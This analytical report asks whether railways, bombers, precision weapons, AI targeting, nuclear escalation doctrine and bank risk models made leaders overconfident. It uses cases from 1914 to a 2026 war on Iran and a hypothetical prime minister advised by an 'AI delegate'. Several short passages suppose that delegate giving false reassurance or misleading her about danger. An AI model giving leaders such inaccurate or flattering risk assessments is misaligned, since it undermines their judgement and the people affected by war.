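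On 1 August 1914 the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east instead of west. Moltke refused. He said that the deployment had taken a year to plan, and that if he improvised another he would arrive in the east with a disorderly crowd of armed men and no supplies. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and that night Wilhelm told Moltke to go ahead in the west.

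In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor built a general explanation on such episodes. He argued that no great power wanted a general war, but all had mobilisation plans that depended on railway timetables, which nobody could change at short notice. Germany's plan included an attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days, so German mobilisation practically meant war.

If Taylor is right, Wilhelm made much the same mistake as the prime minister who thinks she can turn her frigates around, because he assumed until the last afternoon that he could redirect his army. But the episode came too late to explain why Germany fought. Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia that same evening. Moltke's refusal mainly affected whether Germany would also attack France. Moltke may also have been wrong about the trains. The general who ran the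 army's railway section later argued in a detailed study that he could have sent four of the seven armies east within two weeks.

Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of international politics, gives two reasons for doubting Taylor's explanation in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). First, timetables could have cut negotiations short only if governments had been working on a settlement, and the continental powers gave remarkably little thought to its possible terms. Second, mobilisation and diplomacy were not separate processes, with one overwhelming the other. The danger of war pushes governments to compromise, so a government that bargains hard will tend to hold back its concessions until the danger is acute.

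Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, disagrees with Taylor even more. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. Russia was growing stronger partly through new railways towards its western frontier, which would speed up its mobilisation and ruin the German plan. If Copeland is right, railways contributed to the war more by making German leaders afraid of the future than by making them confident. Stephen Schuker, also replying to Trachtenberg, objects that those leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways.

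Many Europeans expected a short war in 1914. Van Evera (1984) quotes the German chancellor's phrase "brief storm" and describes a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that attackers would win quickly. But he also points out that railways, like machine guns and barbed wire, had made defence easier. Defenders could rush reserves by train to wherever the line was breaking, while attackers had to walk beyond the last working station. The technology alone should have led people to expect a long war.

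The political scientist Jack Snyder traces the error to the armies themselves, since offensive plans gave general staffs prestige, resources and independence from civilians. Not all generals were optimistic, and Moltke had told Wilhelm years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting. The evidence that technology made leaders overconfident in 1914 is therefore weak. There is better evidence that Wilhelm didn't know the limits of his own war plan. An AI delegate might have answered Moltke's objection by drawing up a new timetable in minutes, but it couldn't have made France or Russia stand down.

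### Bombers between the wars

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombers would fly over armies, break the will of civilians and end wars quickly. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1920s, held similar views. Both men wanted air forces independent of armies, and the claim that bombers could win wars by themselves strengthened their case. Their ideas influenced budgets and war plans, but it is hard to find a government that started a major war in the 1930s because it expected bombers alone to win it.

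In Britain, faith in the bomber made leaders more cautious. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the government, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". By 1937 officials, extrapolating from a handful of raids in the First World War, expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in 60 days. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War.

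In September 1938 Hitler was demanding part of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his Cabinet that while flying home over London from a meeting with Hitler, he had imagined a German bomber on the same course and wondered how he could protect the thousands of homes below. Days later, at Munich, he agreed to give Hitler the territory. The German air force couldn't have carried out the attack he feared, and one of its own studies that month had reached the same conclusion.

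Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938. His army was small, the Dominions were reluctant to fight, and he badly wanted peace. A year later Britain declared war, although its government still feared bombers and was moving well over a million people out of the cities. So fear of bombers probably contributed to Britain's caution in 1938, but it wasn't enough to keep Britain out of the war.

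People who exaggerate what a technology will do can become bolder or more timid, depending largely on who they think has the advantage. Boldness can also succeed because the other side is afraid. In March 1939 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czech president, Emil Hácha, gave up what was left of his country without a fight.

### Precision weapons in Kosovo and Iraq

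On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that evening she expected NATO to achieve its aim within a relatively short time. Planners had prepared for only a few days of strikes, but the campaign lasted 78 days. Serbian forces drove some 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, and NATO nearly tripled the number of its aircraft before Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, withdrew his troops.

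Much of the optimism came from Bosnia, where a peace agreement followed a few weeks of NATO bombing in 1995. Guided bombs had performed well there, which partly explains the mistaken forecast. But Croatian and Bosnian troops had also been advancing on the ground, so officials who credited the bombing with the agreement misread what had happened in Bosnia as much as they overrated the bombs.

Precision weapons had a clearer effect on the decision to fight. They let NATO pilots attack from above 15,000 feet, where few Serbian weapons could reach them, and no NATO pilot died in combat. President Bill Clinton announced at the start that he didn't intend to send ground troops to fight in Kosovo, and several allies strongly opposed doing so. If an invasion had been the only option, NATO might well have stayed out. Its leaders judged the risk to their pilots roughly correctly but badly underestimated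 how long Milošević would hold out. The weapons probably made them more willing to fight, much as drones do, whether or not their expectations were accurate.

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told American troops that the war could last "six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." He believed that precision weapons and fast communications allowed a small force to do the work of a large one. The quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2001 seemed to prove him right. The United States and its allies attacked Iraq with fewer than half as many troops as they had gathered in 1991.

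This was a good forecast of the battle. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. But guided bombs that could destroy a tank division were no use for keeping looters out of ministries or persuading Iraqis to accept a new government. Early plans assumed that only about 30,000 American troops would remain by the autumn, but an insurgency kept a much larger force there for years. Nearly 4,500 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis had died by the time the last troops left in December 2011.

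New military technology clearly influenced how many troops President George W. Bush sent to Iraq. It is less clear whether it influenced his decision to invade, because he had other strong motives: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and his belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He might have wanted the war even if it had required half a million troops, as in 1991, though Congress and the public might have been slower to support it.

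American commanders had received a warning in the summer of 2002, when they held a large exercise called Millennium Challenge to test new high-technology methods against an enemy in the Persian Gulf. The officer playing the enemy attacked first and sank much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers restored the ships and carried on. According to Just Security, the official record described the attack as "a controversial event", and the exercise was declared a success. A government testing an AI delegate could easily do the same, treating the AI's worst failure as a flaw in the exercise.

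### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and AI helped American forces choose targets quickly. They struck more than 2,000 targets in less than a week, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cooper said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

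The military may have been able to choose targets faster than it could usefully strike them. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, quotes a book on Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day with language models added. He also reports that planners had largely run out of high-value targets by the time of a ceasefire that spring.

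President Trump had said the Iran war would be over within six weeks, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members.

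The Journal's sources said that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had warned Trump days before the attack that Iran would probably close the strait and strike American forces. In March she had declined to say publicly whether she had given such a warning (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won’t say whether she warned Trump*). Officials benefit from being seen to have been right, so accounts of private meetings deserve some caution. But the danger was also known outside those meetings. Participants in years of American war games said they had repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major attack by closing the strait, according to *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

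Kurdistan24's *WSJ: Trump Was Warned Iran Might Close Strait of Hormuz* relays another Journal report that Trump apparently believed Tehran would back down and American forces could manage any threat to the Strait of Hormuz. If the report is accurate, he overestimated his control over events as well as his chance of winning, which makes his case unusually relevant to the prime minister's.

The published explanations for his confidence don't involve AI. The Times article suggests that he may have expected Iran's government to fall before it could act. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had assured him that this could happen. Some officials thought that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran, because it exported its own oil through it. Iran had also left the strait open after American air strikes in June 2025. In January 2026, American commandos had captured Venezuela's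 president, Nicolás Maduro, in a quick raid. Toft (2026), a scholar of international security, mainly blames overconfidence after that success.

Better information would not necessarily have helped. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that Trump heard the warnings but preferred to listen to people who made action sound easy. Several of his advisers had been blunt, and the CIA director reportedly called toppling Iran's government "farcical". Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) points to cuts at the National Security Council, which left fewer experts to shape Iran policy.

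Some writers suspect that AI played a part in the decision to go to war with Iran. O'Connor writes that the administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems when Trump gave the order, but his evidence concerns how the military fought. He notes, for example, that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January. Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, reports a diplomat's guess that the United States had "presumably" used AI in its strategy. An online post, *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, repeats a claim that AI simulations had projected a rapid collapse of the regime. Neither the Times article nor Just Security's account of the decision supports that claim.

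An AI system would not necessarily have encouraged Trump either. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University, describes asking Anthropic's Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have sent Trump, using only material public by 26 February. The memo put the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10–15% and that of a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and predicted that Iran would move quickly to close the strait. De Waal ran this test after the war had begun. He checked the dates of the sources, but hindsight may still have influenced which ones the model found or how he worded the request.

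There is good evidence that Trump expected a short war, but no public evidence that AI gave him that expectation or led him to attack. The White House hasn't disclosed the details of its planning, and future documents could show, for instance, that a general promised faster results because of Maven. For now, the war can't serve as an example of AI emboldening a leader to fight.

AI may have had more influence on how leaders judged the war once it had begun. Ten days into the campaign, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. The next day Trump reportedly told Axios there was "practically nothing left to target" and the operation might end soon. But Iran didn't need many drones to keep the strait closed. Toft explains that after a few strikes nearby, insurers and shipping companies decided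 the route was unsafe, and tanker traffic stopped. Feldstein cites intelligence reports that Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait by May.

Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". How the war ends depends on things that faster targeting doesn't reveal, such as whether Iran's new leaders think they can outlast an American president and whether insurers will cover tankers. But faster targeting does produce an impressive daily count of destroyed targets, which a leader could easily mistake for a sign that the enemy is about to give in.

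### Confident leaders who were right

Historians write much more about long, disastrous wars than about leaders whose confidence turned out to be justified. In 1870 Prussia moved about 460,000 men to the French frontier by rail in eighteen days, and it captured the French emperor within seven weeks of the declaration of war. Jervis and colleagues observe that people don't agonise over responsibility for that war, partly because Prussia won quickly. In 1991 the United States and its allies used guided bombs against Iraq, then drove its army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Other confident leaders, such as Hitler in Prague, didn't have to fight at all.

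Leaving out such cases can make overconfidence look much more common than it was. Suppose ten governments acquire a new weapon and expect a quick victory, and seven of them win quickly. A historian who studies only the three long wars will find overconfidence in every case, although most of the ten governments forecast correctly.

Overconfidence may even benefit the states that have it. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated competing states, some of which overestimated their own strength. The overconfident states tended to do better than those that judged their strength accurately, partly because the accurate states passed up wars they would probably have won. This result concerns which states gain power, and the additional wars would still be just as deadly for the people in them.

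Leaders have also been overconfident before wars they began with largely familiar weapons. The Soviet Union expected to impose order on Afghanistan quickly in 1979, and Russia expected to take Kyiv within days in 2022. If leaders are about as overconfident without a new technology as with one, then railways and guided bombs added little to their confidence. The few wars described here aren't enough to tell. A fair test would compare governments that had acquired a technology with similar governments that hadn't, and would include crises that ended peacefully.

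They do suggest how a technology can mislead leaders even when it works. Toft calls clean victories "dangerous teachers", because they make the next opponent look as manageable as the last. The bombing of Bosnia came before Kosovo, the defeat of the Taliban before Iraq, and the Venezuelan raid before Iran. Success doesn't always have this effect, since the quick American invasion of Panama in 1989 came before an equally quick victory in Kuwait. But a bloodless success at the shoal could mislead the prime minister in this way, as could a run of minor incidents.

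## Did belief in escalation control make nuclear powers take more risks?

Nuclear strategy makes it easier to distinguish leaders' confidence that they can win a war from their confidence that they can stop it. The leaders who began the wars in Kosovo and Iraq expected to win, so it is hard to tell whether they also believed they could stop the fighting whenever they chose. By the 1960s, few people in Washington expected to win an all-out nuclear war in any useful sense, so anyone who planned to use a few nuclear weapons had to believe that the war would stop before it became all-out. American officials argued for decades about whether a nuclear war could be limited in this way, and the US government has since declassified many of their papers.

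### War in steps

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn divided the path from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war into a ladder of 44 rungs. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The top rung is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal, as The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965) explained. The first use of nuclear weapons comes at rung 15. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using them after that.

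Kahn wanted to counter the belief that the first nuclear explosion would start an unstoppable rush to disaster. On his escalation ladder, each step up requires a decision, so leaders can stop at any rung. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), he didn't mean the ladder as a rigid template, and a country is particularly likely to keep climbing if it is losing at the current level of conflict. This makes it harder to stop at a chosen rung, because the side content to stop there is usually the one that is winning. If the prime minister's frigates drove the builders off the shoal, she would gladly end the confrontation, but her rival would have a reason to send aircraft.

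Governments adopted simpler versions of the idea. Under President John F. Kennedy, the United States moved towards "flexible response", matching its reply to the size of an attack instead of using its whole arsenal at once. NATO's 1967 version had three stages, according to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. The alliance would first defend itself directly. If that failed, it would escalate deliberately, perhaps with a few small nuclear weapons. It would launch a general nuclear attack only after that.

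The main American plan for nuclear war gave a president much less choice. Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that the plan had five attack options in 1971, the smallest of which used about 3,200 bombs and warheads. A briefing on the plan had startled President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in their first days in office. If the Soviet Union destroyed one American base, Nixon could either do nothing or kill tens of millions of people and expect the same in return.

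In January 1974, Nixon ordered the Pentagon to prepare smaller nuclear options. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, defended the policy in a report that March. *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reprints part of the report. Schlesinger wrote that the country needed choices "other than suicide or surrender". He argued that an enemy might not believe the United States would destroy itself over a limited attack, and so might risk one. A smaller reply would be more credible, and if deterrence failed anyway, it would leave some chance of ending the war early. According to the magazine, the consensus is that Schlesinger strengthened deterrence, but the magazine's publisher is an association that supports the Air Force.

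Schlesinger's argument is persuasive for a president whose country has just come under attack. He doesn't need to be sure he can control what follows, because even a modest chance of stopping the war is better than none. The argument is much weaker for a president who is deciding whether to start a confrontation, since he can avoid the risk by staying out. But both presidents would have the same plans. According to Burr, Kissinger wanted limited options partly so that the White House could make more credible nuclear threats in a crisis.

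Officials also disagreed about how large a limited strike should be. General John Meyer, who commanded the US bomber and missile forces, doubted that the Soviets would see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?* describes a 1974 memo in which Kissinger feared instead that too mild a strike would encourage the enemy to carry on or to reply in kind. If both men were right, there may have been no strike both small enough to look limited and large enough to make the Soviets stop.

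In one American war game, players used 54 nuclear weapons in Iran to stop a Soviet invasion. A January 1974 memo nevertheless expressed optimism that such "limited use" could serve as a signal and prevent a wider war, according to the National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015).

### Ball's case against control

In 1981 Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued that command systems would fail too early for anyone to control a nuclear war. Lin (1983), in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, condenses Ball's paper of the same title. A limited war would demand more of those systems than full retaliation, which only required a president to get one order through. He would have to know what the enemy had hit, choose particular targets, reach the right units and keep talking to Moscow while nuclear weapons were exploding.

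Ball examined the equipment and found most of it fragile. The American terminals of the hotline to Moscow were in command centres that the Soviets could easily target, so an attack on Washington would cut the link when the president most needed it. Command aircraft could not stay airborne indefinitely. Natural gas flares had temporarily blinded two American satellites in 1975, and nuclear explosions would do far more damage, partly because they release an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. Ball estimated that the Soviets could leave the command system unable to support a measured response by using just 2% of their warheads. Leaders who expected to lose contact with their weapons would also be tempted to fire them while they still could. He concluded that, in practice, a president would still have to choose between massive retaliation and no response.

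Ball thought that control could last beyond the first explosion. Eureka Street quotes him as accepting that a few careful strikes might have a good effect, but not that leaders could stay in control after "several tens" of detonations. The International Institute for Strategic Studies put the limit at between 50 and 100 detonations in its survey for 1980, according to the newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. The 54 weapons in the Iran game were within that range.

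The Pentagon had reached a similar conclusion about a decade before Ball. A study Kissinger requested in 1969 found that the United States could carry out a prepared attack well, but that its command centres were not fit for a limited nuclear war. The government adopted limited options anyway. A later official memo, published by the National Security Archive, said the United States had a doctrine but only part of the capability to carry it out.

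Better equipment could fix some of the faults Ball found, and an AI delegate might make good decisions with less information than a human staff would need. But Ball also pointed out that both adversaries have to show restraint, which one side's equipment can't guarantee. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the growing vulnerability of command systems outside the United States is now the greater danger. Even if the prime minister's links worked perfectly, her delegate might reach an agreement with the rival government that nobody could pass on to the rival's ships.

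### The Proud Prophet wargame

In 1983 the Pentagon tested its war plans in a secret game called Proud Prophet, with several hundred participants. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the other players. A team of American officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet Union. The Pentagon has blacked out much of its report on the game, so War Room's account relies mainly on two people who took part, Paul Bracken and Phillip Karber, and on a journalist's article.

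The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, followed by an invasion. When the invaders started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and the front stabilised. This was a natural place to stop, but both sides moved on to larger weapons, first against ports and bridges and then against military bases, heavily damaging nearby cities. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. In the end Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game's death toll reached half a billion.

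American planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike. We can't know from the game whether real Soviet leaders would have done so, because Americans were playing them. The game was also run only once. In a more recent American study, players fought an imaginary war between the United States and China 15 times, and three of the games ended in general nuclear war, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money. Escalation to general nuclear war is therefore not inevitable, but a one in five chance of it would be a very high risk to accept.

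Proud Prophet is better evidence about what the American players believed. Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey discarded many of the existing strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons, because they found them irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. If Bracken is right, two of the most senior people in the Pentagon had some trust in these concepts and became more cautious after seeing them fail.

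### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had sent the missiles secretly and planned to announce them once they were in place. President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop further shipments and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

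Neither man had full control of events. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake the same day, and the crisis also produced several false warnings of missile attack. Kennedy's military advisers kept pressing for an invasion of Cuba. Chatham House, the London think tank, says this was partly because they believed they could easily overpower the Cuban army and underestimated how many Soviet troops were there. They also didn't know that warheads for short-range nuclear weapons had already reached the island.

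Chatham House argues that the crisis turned only when both leaders increasingly feared that they couldn't control escalation. The timing mostly supports this, but Khrushchev's fear began before the worst accidents. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy, comparing the crisis to a knotted rope that both men were pulling tighter, and offered to settle. The next day's events probably made him settle sooner. He also had other reasons to give way, since the United States had many more nuclear weapons and far stronger forces around Cuba.

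The leaders could still choose how to react to events they hadn't ordered. This is the main point of *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023), which criticises theories in which an accident leads to nuclear war more or less automatically. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier in the week to attack the launch site if a U-2 was lost, but when one was, Kennedy decided to wait. Pauly and McDermott stress that a frightened or humiliated leader might have chosen differently.

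In the Cuban missile crisis, an AI delegate might have worked out quickly that Moscow hadn't ordered the attack on the U-2, which would have made Kennedy's restraint easier. But both leaders also feared losing control of the crisis, and that fear was fairly accurate. If the delegate had assured them that the crisis was under control, they would have had less reason to make concessions that weekend.

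### From Cuba to Vietnam

Cyrus Vance, the US deputy defence secretary in the mid-1960s, later recalled that he and his colleagues had seen the gradual use of force succeed in the Cuban missile crisis and expected the same result in Vietnam. In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. It started with a short list of targets and expanded gradually, to give the North's leaders a chance to avoid heavier bombing by ending their support for the insurgency in the South. They continued that support through more than three years of bombing.

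Scholars disagree about how much Cuba had to do with this. H. R. McMaster, a historian and army officer, treats it as an important reason that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in both crises, came to favour graduated pressure. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the historical comparisons that Johnson's advisers drew in 1965 and found that the Korean War influenced them most. China had entered that war in 1950 as American troops approached its border, and the advisers feared that heavy bombing of North Vietnam would bring it in again.

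Khong argues that Johnson raised the pressure slowly because he feared losing control, not because he was sure of keeping it. Both explanations may be partly right, since officials could fear China and still think that small steps would let them manage the danger. Vance's recollection is good evidence that the Cuban missile crisis made some of them more confident in gradual escalation. The evidence that this confidence led Johnson to fight is much weaker, because he also feared the consequences at home and abroad of letting South Vietnam fall.

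### When nuclear war seems unlikely

Kennedy and Khrushchev feared escalation, but in the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965, leaders start smaller wars because they are confident that neither side will let the fighting go nuclear.

Suppose a government expects to gain *G* from seizing a border district, at a cost *C* in ordinary fighting. There is a probability *q* that the war goes nuclear, which would cost it *L*. It will attack if

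*G* > *C* + *qL*.

If *G* is 10, *C* is 4 and *L* is 1,000 (all invented values), the government attacks only if *q* is below 0.6%. At 1%, the expected cost is 14, so the government does not attack, and the risk of nuclear war from this source is zero. If something reduces *q* to 0.1%, the expected cost falls to 5 and the government attacks. Five such wars would raise the total risk of nuclear war from zero to about 0.5%, even though the government judged every figure correctly.

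*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) reaches a compatible result with a much fuller model. In that model, the probability of conventional war falls dramatically when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. But the paradox emboldens only leaders who believe that the nuclear balance is stable, and many did not. In the 1970s most American decision-makers were far from convinced that deterrence was robust, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*.

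### Kargil

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts above the Indian town of Kargil. India discovered them in May 1999 and fought uphill with artillery and aircraft to drive them out, but its government forbade its forces to cross the line. In July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Bill Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw. More than 500 Indian soldiers had died, and Pakistan's losses are disputed.

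The Kargil war seems to fit the paradox very well, since Pakistan began a limited war within a year of its nuclear tests and the war stayed limited. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why it didn't become a full-scale war. But India also had another reason for restraint, since staying on its own side of the Line of Control won it foreign support.

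It is harder to establish that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan to start the war. The scholars Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang think the weapons did, though only for a time. In their view, the weapons led Pakistan to pursue its existing aims more vigorously but did not give it larger aims or better results. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* interprets the Kargil episode differently and rejects even this limited claim.

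Pakistan's military planning before its 1998 nuclear tests gives some support to the sceptics. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, said that she had turned down a similar plan in the 1990s, and the army had resented India's seizure of the nearby Siachen Glacier since 1984, so the wish for such an operation was older than the tests. But a new army chief, Pervez Musharraf, took over a few months after the tests, and either change could explain why an old plan went ahead. Pakistan had also been able to build a bomb for about a decade by then, so it is hard to say when any emboldening should have started.

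Even if nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan's planners, they may not have believed that they could control escalation. S. Paul Kapur, a political scientist, argues that the danger of a war getting out of hand helped Pakistan because it deterred full Indian retaliation and brought in foreign mediators. On this view, Pakistan's generals took the risk because the situation was dangerous. A leader with an AI delegate could trust it to prevent a disaster while also counting on her rival to fear one.

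### Larger comparisons

Researchers have also compared thousands of pairs of states over time. A well-known 2009 study by Robert Rauchhaus seemed to confirm the paradox. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller repeated the analysis using methods they considered better and got very different results.

| | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| War, both states have nuclear weapons | Much less likely | No significant difference |
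| Smaller conflicts, both have them | More likely | No significant difference |
| War, only one has them | More likely | Not more likely |
| Smaller conflicts, only one has them | More likely | More likely |

Earlier estimates implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this to a computational error that exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. So few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons that one or two wars, such as Kargil, can change the result. Bell and Miller's failure to find a difference is therefore not strong evidence that there is none.

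Bell and Miller found more small conflicts between pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons. They think this is because states expand their interests after acquiring the weapons, not because the weapons make it safer to attack stronger neighbours. If they are right, risk compensation doesn't explain the extra conflicts. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed the data and found that even this effect was less robust than Bell and Miller had claimed. All of these comparisons measured whether countries had nuclear weapons, not what their leaders believed about controlling a war.

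### Cause or excuse

A leader's belief in control causes risk-taking only if the leader would have held back without that belief. If the leader already meant to take the risk, the belief is an excuse. Historians can't rerun the decision, but they can check whether the belief came before the policy and how the leader reacted to evidence against it.

By both tests, Kissinger's confidence looks more like a result of his policy than a cause of it. He was already discussing "smaller packages" of nuclear weapons in February 1969, before the Pentagon had studied whether its command centres could handle them. In August 1973 he said the Soviets would be looking for excuses not to escalate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, replied that they might escalate through a misunderstanding. That December, State Department planners warned Kissinger of "overconfidence" in nuclear escalation.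 He wrote on their paper that it was good but he disagreed with much of it. He wanted limited nuclear options because he feared a president without them would be paralysed in a crisis. No president has ordered a limited nuclear strike, so any confidence the plans created did not lead to their use.

In Vietnam, officials recommended a risky policy without much confidence that it would work. In February 1965, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy urged President Johnson to bomb the North, putting the chance of success between 25% and 75%. Players in the Pentagon's SIGMA wargames had already found that bombing might not make the North give in. More accurate forecasts would probably not have changed Bundy's advice, because he thought the policy worthwhile even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that the United States hadn't done all it could.

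The best evidence that belief in escalation control affects risk-taking comes from people who lost that belief. Khrushchev and Kennedy settled as they grew more afraid of losing control of events, and Weinberger and Vessey reportedly gave up plans for early nuclear use after the Proud Prophet war game. An AI delegate that kept leaders confident in such situations could remove a restraint on them. These cases are stronger evidence that false confidence would prolong a crisis than that it would start one.

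The prime minister already wanted to stop the building work when her delegate put the chance of serious fighting at one in a hundred. If she would have sent the frigates even at one in ten, the estimate was only an excuse. But it could still make a confrontation more likely by persuading a cabinet that would otherwise have refused to let the ships sail.

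## What happened when banks trusted models to measure their risk?

Banks record how risky they think a position is, how much risk they will allow and how much they lost. Governments rarely record these things, so it is easier to tell with banks whether a belief about risk changed what people did. Since the 1990s, large banks have used statistical models to measure the risk of their trading, and they often let traders hold larger positions when the models show less risk.

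### Leverage and value at risk

*Leverage* means using borrowed money to make a larger investment. An investor who has $10 million and borrows $90 million can buy $100 million of bonds. If the bonds rise by 5%, she makes $5 million, half of what she put in. If they fall by 10%, she loses her entire $10 million.

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the loss that a model expects a position to exceed on only a given share of days. If a trading desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one day in a hundred. A simple way to calculate it is

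VaR = 2.33 × daily standard deviation × size of the position.

The standard deviation measures how much the position's value typically moves in a day. The 2.33 comes from the bell curve, where only 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Very large losses are more common in real markets than on a bell curve. VaR also doesn't indicate how bad the worst days will be.

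Suppose a bank gives a trading desk a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $10 million. If the estimated standard deviation of returns is 1%, VaR is 2.33% of the position, so the desk can hold $429 million. If a new model halves that estimate, the same limit lets the desk hold $858 million.

| | Old model | New model, if it is right | New model, if the old one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated daily standard deviation | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
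| True daily standard deviation | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Largest position allowed | $429 million | $858 million | $858 million |
| True VaR | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Days a year with a loss above $10 million | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | About 30 |

A desk that always uses its whole limit behaves like Wilde's thermostat, because the bank's rules fix the target level of risk and the desk adjusts its position to match. But a new model changes only the estimate of risk, whereas better brakes make a car safer at a given speed. If the estimate is wrong and the desk takes a larger position because of it, no added safety offsets the extra risk. An AI delegate that both steers the frigates and estimates the danger could make the prime minister safer while also misleading her about the danger.

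### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One of the office's London traders held such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

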